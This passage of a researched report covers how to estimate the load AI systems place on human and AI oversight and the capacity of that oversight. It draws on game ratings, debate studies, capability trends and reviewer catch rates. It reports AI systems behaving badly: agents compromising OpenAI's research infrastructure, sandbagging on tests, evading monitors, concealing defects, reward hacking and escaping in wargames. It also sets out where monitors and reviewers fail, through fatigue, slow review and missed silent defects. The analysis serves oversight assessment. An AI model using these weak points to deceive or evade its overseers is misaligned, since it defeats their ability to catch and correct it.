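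Each added step makes every game easier for the overseer but creates another chance to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. If the target system is 400 points ahead in general ability, a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, the overseer leads by 200 points in each game, wins each 76% of the time, and wins both 58% of the time. Three steps reduce the overall chance to 56%, so two are best.

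If overseers had no built-in advantage, oversight would succeed 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that, when both sides gain equally from general ability, one step is best if the game strongly favours the opponent. If it strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability.

They then applied the formula to the lines they had fitted, choosing the best number of steps for each game.

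| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code review | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games, at 51.7%, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues point out that random players almost never win the other games. If judges either know the answer or toss a coin, a 51.7% success rate implies that they know the answer in only 3.4% of cases, which would make debate the worst of the four.

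The same 400-point gap in general ability can also produce different gaps in game ratings, depending on how capable the two sides are. Suppose that an overseer has a 200-point advantage in game rating when both sides have a general ability of 1200, but gains only half a point of game rating for each further point of general ability, while its opponent gains a full point. An overseer at 1200 facing an opponent at 1600 would be 200 points behind in the game and win 24% of the time. If both were 400 points more capable, the overseer would be 400 points behind and win 9% of the time. An assessor who knows only the gap in general ability therefore cannot predict the result.

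The 400-point estimates are extrapolations too. The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 points apart, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points more capable. The researchers extended their straight lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side would reach a ceiling. Nested oversight would work better than estimated if opponents reached a ceiling first, and worse if overseers did. The online summary reports near-zero success at gaps of about 1,000 points, although the paper's curve for debate levels off near 50%.

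### Uncertainty in the ratings

Engels and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for individual ratings but gave the success rates at 400 points as single figures. Including the uncertainty in the ratings would change those success rates.

Suppose an assessor estimates that an overseer leads by 400 Elo points in a game, with a standard deviation of 300. This standard deviation represents only the assessor's uncertainty about the lead, because the Elo formula already includes random variation between games. Averaging the formula over the possible leads raises the probability that the overseer fails from 9% to 17%. Much of the increase comes from the 9% chance that the overseer is the weaker player.

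| Overseer's estimated lead | Failure probability if the estimate is exact | Failure probability with an SD of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 91% | 83% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 24% | 32% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 17% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 3.3% |

As before, averaging moves the failure probability towards 50%. Single-step success rates of about 10%, like those for code review and the wargame, may therefore be too low, since averaging would raise them. Averaging would also make very low failure probabilities hard to justify. With a lead of 800 points, the averaged failure probability is more than three times the exact one.

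The standard deviation of 300 is an illustration. The Arena ratings in the study had 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 8 points on either side, because so many people had voted. Systematic errors can be larger. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared ratings based on AI judges' verdicts with those based on human votes. One common method underrated the weakest quarter of models by an average of 61 points and overrated the strongest quarter by 40. Both kinds of error are well below 300 points, but they don't include the uncertainty from extrapolating to more capable models or from the difference between a game and real oversight.

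Rating systems can carry their own uncertainty. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, fit ratings to AI models' results in ten games and estimate the variance of each rating difference:

$$V_{ij} = C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij}$$

The first two terms are the variances of the two ratings. The last term subtracts twice their covariance, because errors that affect both ratings equally cancel out. Dividing the estimated difference by √V gives a reliability index for the claim that one model is stronger than the other, and the researchers schedule fewer games between pairs whose order is already clear. The index measures confidence in that order, not how often the stronger model wins. For example, a model that leads by 100 points, with a standard deviation of 20 on that estimate, is almost certainly stronger but still loses 36% of its games against the other model.

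*DataTrace* (2026) uses Glicko-2, an extension of Elo that stores an uncertainty with every rating, to rate AI agents against the tasks they attempt. An assessor could rate reviewers against planted errors in the same way, without an AI opponent. *DataTrace* warns that such ratings are comparable only when the tasks, tools, instructions and budgets are the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that ratings from separate competitions cannot be subtracted directly from one another, because each competition has its own zero point.

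### What a win in these games leaves out

In most of these games, researchers instruct a model to act against its overseer. The win rates therefore estimate P(L > C | M), the probability of failure given misbehaviour. In the wargame, oversight succeeded 9.4% of the time, but the corresponding 90.6% chance of escape applies only if the AI system tries to escape, which it may never do. Engels and colleagues suggest that more realistic games could yield an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, and they define a "control half-life" for repeated trials. Calculating either figure would also require an estimate of how often systems misbehave.

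A model prompted to play an adversary may not be very good at it. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models for the role, but they could not do this with many of the commercial models. Training may make a large difference in debate, where their prompted debaters did not become harder to judge as they became more capable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate and concluded that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. The debate result from Engels and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about how hard trained debaters would be to judge.

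The rules also affect what counts as success. In code review, the overseer wins if its opponent fails to produce a working fault, even if the overseer would have missed one. An overseer that flagged every program would never lose, but a software company would soon ignore its warnings. In the wargame, an escape counts if a narrator is persuaded that it happened. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing a plan is very different from carrying it out.

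Oversight also requires acting on a problem once it is noticed. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) simulated a used-car sale in which the AI seller had instructions to conceal a defect. A small AI monitor read the seller's reasoning and warned the AI buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers that received warnings walked away more often, but the less capable ones often failed to turn a warning into a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals. A rating from a detection game would overstate the capacity of an overseer that could not act on what it found.

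Nested oversight adds two assumptions. The first is that defeating a model in the game makes it trustworthy enough to oversee the next one, which the experiments did not test because they covered only single steps. The second is that the steps are independent, as the product formula assumes. If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, both succeed 58% of the time under independence, but the figure could be anywhere from 52% to 76% depending on how the steps are related. Shared uncertainty about the ratings would raise it, while a subtle flaw that survived the first step and weakened the next overseer would lower it.

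*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that ratings from games between AI models only measure the models relative to each other, so they cannot be compared with human ability. Laboratories may not use such methods at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols like debate to oversee models in production.

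### Later games and newer models

The models in the study are now well behind the best available, and later work conflicts with some of its results. The study's overseers gained more than their opponents in Mafia, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in a similar game, *Among Us*, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The earlier online version, *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, covers 810 games between 11 models. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as deceivers than the other models, but were about as good as them at detecting deception.

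Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which may explain the disagreement. The rules of Among Us may also contribute, since honest players can win by finishing their tasks without identifying the deceivers. A high rating as a deceiver also does not necessarily reflect skill at deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that deception rarely improved a model's chance of winning.

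Outside games, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks, then tested whether other models could catch them by reading their written reasoning. Larger monitors caught more, but stronger models were harder to catch, so oversight load and capacity both grew with capability. The largest monitor, with 72 billion parameters, was little better than one with 14 billion, which could be an early sign of a ceiling on oversight capacity.

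General ability may be a poor guide to either rating. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 did best. They also ran about 31,500 games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, and rated models separately in each role because ordinary Elo mixes a player's skill with the advantages of its role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly as the Seer, a villager with private information. A single rating across all overseer roles would hide this weakness.

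In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine AI monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy on a detection task. The shortfall showed no relationship to general capability, though a sample of nine models could have revealed only a strong one. Telling seven of the models what to compare removed 61% of their shortfall. On tasks like this, better instructions may increase oversight capacity more than a better model would.

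Debate has received the most attention. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. The judge's ability did not predict when debate would help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. With one pair of advisers, the collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones, so the same overseer's capacity can differ between procedures.

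In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), volunteers chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human result suggests that debate can increase people's oversight capacity, but they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time after reading one.

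*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) starts from an acceptable failure rate instead of using ratings. Several weak overseers score each action an AI agent proposes, and the method penalizes actions they score very differently from a safe default. The penalty increases after each failure and decreases after each success, until the failure rate settles at or below the target. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, failure rates came close to the targets. The method doesn't require an estimate of the agent's capability, but it needs a default action that really is safe, and someone has to notice each failure in time to adjust the penalty.

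## Estimating the load that AI places on oversight

In a game, both sides get their ratings from the same results, but an organisation whose AI systems are already at work has no such results and has to estimate load and capacity separately. Measurements of AI capability are the easiest figures to find for load, but load also depends on how an organisation uses that capability. Suppose one company uses a model to draft letters that an employee reads before sending, and another runs fifty copies of the same model overnight with permission to change customer accounts. The second company's overseers have far more to do, even though the model is equally capable in both.

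### Five components of load

The load on overseers has five main components: the difficulty of the AI's work, its volume, the speed at which the AI acts, the scope of its permissions, and how well its faults are hidden. Different components matter for different failure events.

Difficulty and concealment determine whether reviewers miss an error. Difficulty is the time or skill a reviewer needs to find an error that nobody has tried to hide. Concealment increases the time or skill needed. For example, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is harder to find if the AI has also written a plausible explanation of where the figure came from.

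Volume determines overload. If N items arrive in a period and each needs a review time T, the load is the sum of N review times. When the review times are independent of one another and of N, the mean and variance of the load are

$$\mathrm{E}[L] = \mathrm{E}[N]\,\mathrm{E}[T], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathrm{E}[N]\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(N)\,\mathrm{E}[T]^2$$

A patent office like Naito's that receives an average of 200 filings a month, at an average of three hours each, has a mean load of 600 reviewer hours. If review times have a standard deviation of two hours and exactly 200 filings arrive every month, the load has a standard deviation of 28 hours and exceeds a capacity of 700 hours in about one month in 5,000. If the number of filings also varies, with a standard deviation of 60, the load's standard deviation is 182 hours and the load exceeds capacity in 29% of months. An assessor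 therefore needs a record of how volume varies, which monthly averages do not provide.

The AI's speed matters most for late responses. In that calculation, load is the time people need and capacity is the time available before harm. A faster AI reduces capacity rather than raising load, but the margin shrinks either way. In the earlier example with wide spreads, people needed a median of 12 minutes, had a median of 30, and were too late in 18% of incidents. If the AI acted twice as fast, the median time available would fall to 15 minutes, and people would be too late in 41% of incidents.

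What an AI system can access determines how many kinds of damage its overseers have to look for and how much they have to undo. Sienicki and Sienicki treat access as a condition of risk separate from capability. However, a system may be able to reach more than its list of permissions shows. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions.

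Restricting one system can also move load to others. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used to train and test Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An assessor looking only at Astra would have recorded a large drop in activity, but the company's overseers still had almost as much training to watch.

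### What current measurements cover

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model).

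For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each session succeeded and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. The company left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. The average success rate for each range of estimated human times shows roughly how success varies with difficulty, but not how hard the agents' mistakes were to find.

The September report also has a figure that is closer to measuring load. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If interventions were independent and equally likely at any moment, they would average at least 0.7 per task. But the count includes only the interventions people chose to make, so it leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

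*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a human professional's on real freelance projects. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The index is an average percentage and does not give a distribution of difficulty.

AI systems that fail less often can require more careful review. In October 2025, a client who rejected every project without looking would have been right 97.5% of the time. If an agent succeeded on 40% of projects, rejecting them all would be right only 60% of the time, and the client would have to examine the work to know which projects to accept.

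METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in human time. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each AI system's results. In the simplest version, the probability that the system completes a task of length t is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where h is the "time horizon", the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a load-capacity model with the AI's ability as the strength, as in Chen and colleagues' study of agents. It therefore describes the spread in what the AI can do. To turn it into a load on overseers, an assessor would also need the mix of tasks in a deployment and the time people take to check each one.

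In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and the longest tasks were few and often had guessed completion times. The interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. Treating each half as part of a lognormal curve gives a logarithmic standard deviation of about 0.42 below the estimate and 0.87 above it. Both are larger than the knowledge uncertainty of 0.3 for the illustrative component in the discussion of fragility curves.

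METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and uses longer, more open-ended tasks to address this problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A single time horizon would overstate what these models can do on such tasks. It may still understate the load on oversight, because work without a clear right answer also takes more judgment to check.

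The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

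The September report gives figures for the volume of agent activity at one company. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers, or about 25 agent-hours per eight-hour day. If each agent-hour needed 5 minutes of review, checking everything would take a researcher about two hours a day. At 20 minutes, it would take more than the whole day. OpenAI has not published how many minutes of review each agent-hour needs, so the volume of agent activity cannot be converted into reviewer hours.

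In the same report, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If usage is lognormal, its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1.9 and its mean is roughly six times the median. Most of the load on overseers would then come from a small number of very heavy users. These figures only cover variation between people, but overload also depends on variation from week to week.

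Concealment is harder to measure, because a well-hidden fault leaves little evidence. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which the models pursued harmful goals under monitoring. They counted a case as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and a weaker AI monitor that read the full record afterwards did not notice. They also scored each model separately on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring. The product of the three scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates.

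With only 13 models, that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.95. The failure rate also combines two probabilities that are separate in the load-capacity calculation. A rate of 20% could belong to a model that always achieves the harmful goal and goes unnoticed one time in five, or to one that achieves it one time in five and always goes unnoticed. The second model places a much greater load on its monitor.

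None of these studies measures how quickly deployed systems could cause harm or how broad their permissions are. An organisation has to rely on its own incident logs and access records for both.

### How fast the load is growing

An estimate of load is valid only for the date it was measured. An assessor can use a growth rate to project the estimate to the date of a decision, but the effect of any error in the rate grows with each year projected. If the current mean load has a standard deviation of s, the annual growth has a standard deviation of r, and the two errors are independent, the projected mean after t years has a variance of s² + t²r².

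*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. In more recent figures, the doubling time is near four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the first rate and by a factor of 8 at the second.

This trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size equals about five months of progress. The trend could also be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but this possibility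 is untested.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

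The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as statistical error. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

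Outsiders can't resolve much of this uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the published data points can be interpreted in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits them with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Unlike the jump, faster growth keeps adding to the load.

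The difference matters within two years. In the standard example, mean capacity is 50 and mean load is 20. Suppose mean load would rise by 5 a year at the earlier pace, while capacity and both standard deviations stay the same.

| Pace of growth relative to the earlier rate | Failure probability after one year | Failure probability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 1.3 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
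| 2.0 | 3.2% | 18% |
| 3.0 | 8.2% | 50% |

Ellingwood's method for turning an expert's range into a distribution also works here. For a range of 1.3 to 3, it gives a median of 1.97, close to METR's central estimate. The averaged failure probability after two years is about 21% if the range has a 90% chance of containing the true pace, and about 26% if that chance is 68%. METR's phrase "would not be surprised" does not specify how likely the range is to contain the true pace.

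The table assumes that load grows in proportion to the index, which nobody has shown. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. For example, if the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 40%, its successes would increase sixteenfold but its failures would fall by only 38%. An assessor can avoid choosing between these figures by measuring growth in the load itself, for instance by recording how much longer the same reviewers take to find each new model's errors.

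Most evidence of faster growth also comes from work that is easy to check. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared how well steady and accelerating trends predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Progress in these fields may be a poor guide to progress on work that is hard to check.

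The volume of AI work can grow faster than its difficulty. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long. The median researcher's daily usage then rose from about $600 in the September report to $2,400 in the November report, though spending also depends on which models people choose. Growth this fast cannot continue for long, but annual staffing reviews would be too infrequent to catch it.

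AI may be raising the growth rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Partly because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If they are right, projecting even the doubled rate forward would underestimate the load.

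### Errors in both directions

Capability tests can understate what a system can do. The test may be too easy to distinguish strong models, as with Opus 4.6, or the testers may not have found the best instructions and tools. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Huang and colleagues include it among the behaviours they score. An assessor who trusts a low result would underestimate the load from the systems that are hardest to oversee.

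Published results also lag behind the models that companies use internally. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so their results do not measure the load on overseers inside a laboratory that already has a stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, nearly four months earlier.

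Tests can also overstate what AI systems do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success on benchmarks with the length they complete at the same rate inside companies. For equivalent models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The benchmark figures were converted from a general capability index. Critics have objected to that conversion and pointed out that some workplace tasks may be impossible.

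Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Together with their 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, this suggests that doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by only about a third. If so, many failures occur in short tasks, and overseers who checked only the long ones would miss them. Lower performance at work does not necessarily mean a lower load on oversight, since people have to find those failures too.

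A capability score also does not show what a system tends to do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores in Huang and colleagues' study, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulations, partly because it was better at evading the monitor. In the same study, letting Qwen models reason before answering increased both their capability and their misaligned motives. If this holds more widely, the probability of misbehaviour, P(M), and the load given misbehaviour may rise together, so an assessor should not project one while holding the other constant.

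The table lists the inputs an assessor would need for each component of load.

| Input | Unit | Distribution | Growth rate | Best available source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Time a specialist needs to find the error | Only for doing tasks, as success by task length | Task length doubles every four to seven months | Kinniment and colleagues; OpenAI | Time to check work, and the mix of tasks in use |
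| Volume | Reviewer hours needed per week | Median and 90th percentile of AI spending per researcher | Agent time per human workday more than tripled in about eleven weeks | OpenAI | Review minutes per agent-hour, and weekly variation |
| Speed | Minutes from first signal to harm | None published | Unknown | The organisation's incident logs | Timed incidents and drills |
| Reach | Systems the AI can change, and hours needed to undo the changes | None published | Unknown | The organisation's access records | Access the AI could gain without permission |
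| Concealment | Extra time needed to find a hidden fault | Failure rates for 13 models in simulations | Unknown | Huang and colleagues | Miss rates given misbehaviour, with human reviewers |

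## Estimating the capacity of oversight

For each load in that table, the assessor has to estimate a capacity in the same units. If a hidden fault takes a specialist 40 minutes to find, the assessor also has to know how often the organisation's own reviewers find faults of that kind. A few researchers have planted faults in AI work and counted how many reviewers caught. Catch rates differ so much between kinds of fault that no single figure for human capacity would be useful.

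### What overseers need

To stop an AI system from doing damage, overseers need evidence of what it is doing, time to examine the evidence, the skill to recognise a problem, the authority to intervene, and a working means of correction. Sienicki and Sienicki's list of what a reviewer needs includes all of these except skill. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) counts oversight as effective only if the overseer has causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. By this standard, a reviewer who could catch a fault but won't make the effort lacks fitting intentions and adds no capacity.

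Because overseers need every component, a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that evidence, time, authority and correction are each adequate on 99% of occasions, but skill is adequate on only 60%. If the components are independent, oversight works on 58% of occasions. Perfecting the other four would raise this to just 60%, while raising skill to 99% would raise it to 95%. More generally, if the assessor can express each component in the units of the load, capacity on any occasion equals the smallest of them, and

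$$1 - F_C(x) = \prod_i \big[1 - F_i(x)\big]$$

where F_i is the cumulative distribution of component i. No single component sets the limit if several are equally mediocre. Five components that are each adequate on 90% of occasions give working oversight on 59%, and perfecting any one of them raises this only to 66%.

Oversight is sometimes limited more by how fast people can respond than by their skill. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the case as evidence that a single accepted change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Better reviewers might have caught the fault beforehand, but once trading began, the losses depended on how fast people could stop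 the software.

miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of the coding traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. That is soon enough to catch a flaw before the company releases the code, but too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database during a session.

Authority may be unclear even where the other components are strong. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends. The public record doesn't show who would later withdraw the model, although someone inside the company may have that job.

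### How well people catch planted faults

The largest test of human reviewers comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve its commands. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and slipped a dangerous command into the requests for permission. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

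With so many testers, sampling error leaves the average catch rate between about 12% and 16%. Other sources of uncertainty are larger. Paid testers may care less about damage than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result when it switched the default to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier takes over most approvals. Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest that inattention is common there too. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. But Hyrax adds that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to examine a plan more closely than the individual commands that follow.

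In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced where reviewers fail by giving 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
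|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The first stage, checking a relevant risk, is the weakest. If every participant had done this and the later rates had stayed the same, they would have fixed 65% of the defects by this route instead of 37%. Perfecting all three later stages would have raised the figure only to 56%. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory test, but often they just ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to review its own code.

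Participants usually could not tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asks its reviewers how well they are doing will therefore learn little about its oversight capacity. Programming skill was a better guide. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

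The defect itself mattered even more. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot tests. Anyone who had used only one of these tasks would have badly misjudged what the participants could do.

A reviewer may also be careful in one part of the job and careless in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the developers who checked all or nearly all of the agent's code with care, 61% still regularly let some kind of action through, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who did not. Code review and action approval therefore need separate estimates of capacity.

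Better tools do not reliably increase oversight capacity. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the mental workload of people trying to understand code, whatever their experience. The paper attributes this to the added work of managing the assistant and checking its answers. Saving reviewers time may still help an overloaded team, but the team still needs to measure what reviewers miss.

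### When reviewers disagree or tire

Planted faults have a known answer, but people disagree about whether many agent actions are faults. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had three reviewers label each one as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. The reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant person, so the results are only a rough guide to how much people would disagree.

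Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A_o is the observed share of pairs of labels that match, and A_e is the share that would match if reviewers used each label as often as they do now but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if half of all labels are "safe", 30% are "approval" and 20% are "forbidden", random labels match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Reviewers who agree 70% of the time then have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.52. Turan found the same value, which statisticians conventionally call moderate agreement.

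Kappa measures consistency, and reviewers can agree and all be wrong. When agreement is low, the miss rate depends on which reviewer is treated as correct. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. If the cautious reviewer is right, the pragmatic one missed at least 42 of 80 risky actions. If the pragmatic reviewer is right, at least 42 of those 80 were false alarms. An organisation therefore has to decide whose judgement defines a fault before it measures capacity.

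Turan then simulated a guard program that allows some actions automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer who tires. On the nth review, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(n) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, n - n_0)\big)$$

where n₀ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If n₀ is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches one in five from the 65th onwards. Safety first rose and then fell as the guard sent more cases to the reviewer. At the best setting, the guard sent 64% of actions for review and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent everything, 57% got through. With an n₀ of 50, the best share was 72%, and the corresponding figures were 22% and 39%.

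The fall in safety follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, not from observations of people. Anthropic's test supports the general idea, since catch rates dropped by about two-thirds over a long session. It does not support Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything, because Anthropic's testers caught about one in six.

### AI monitors

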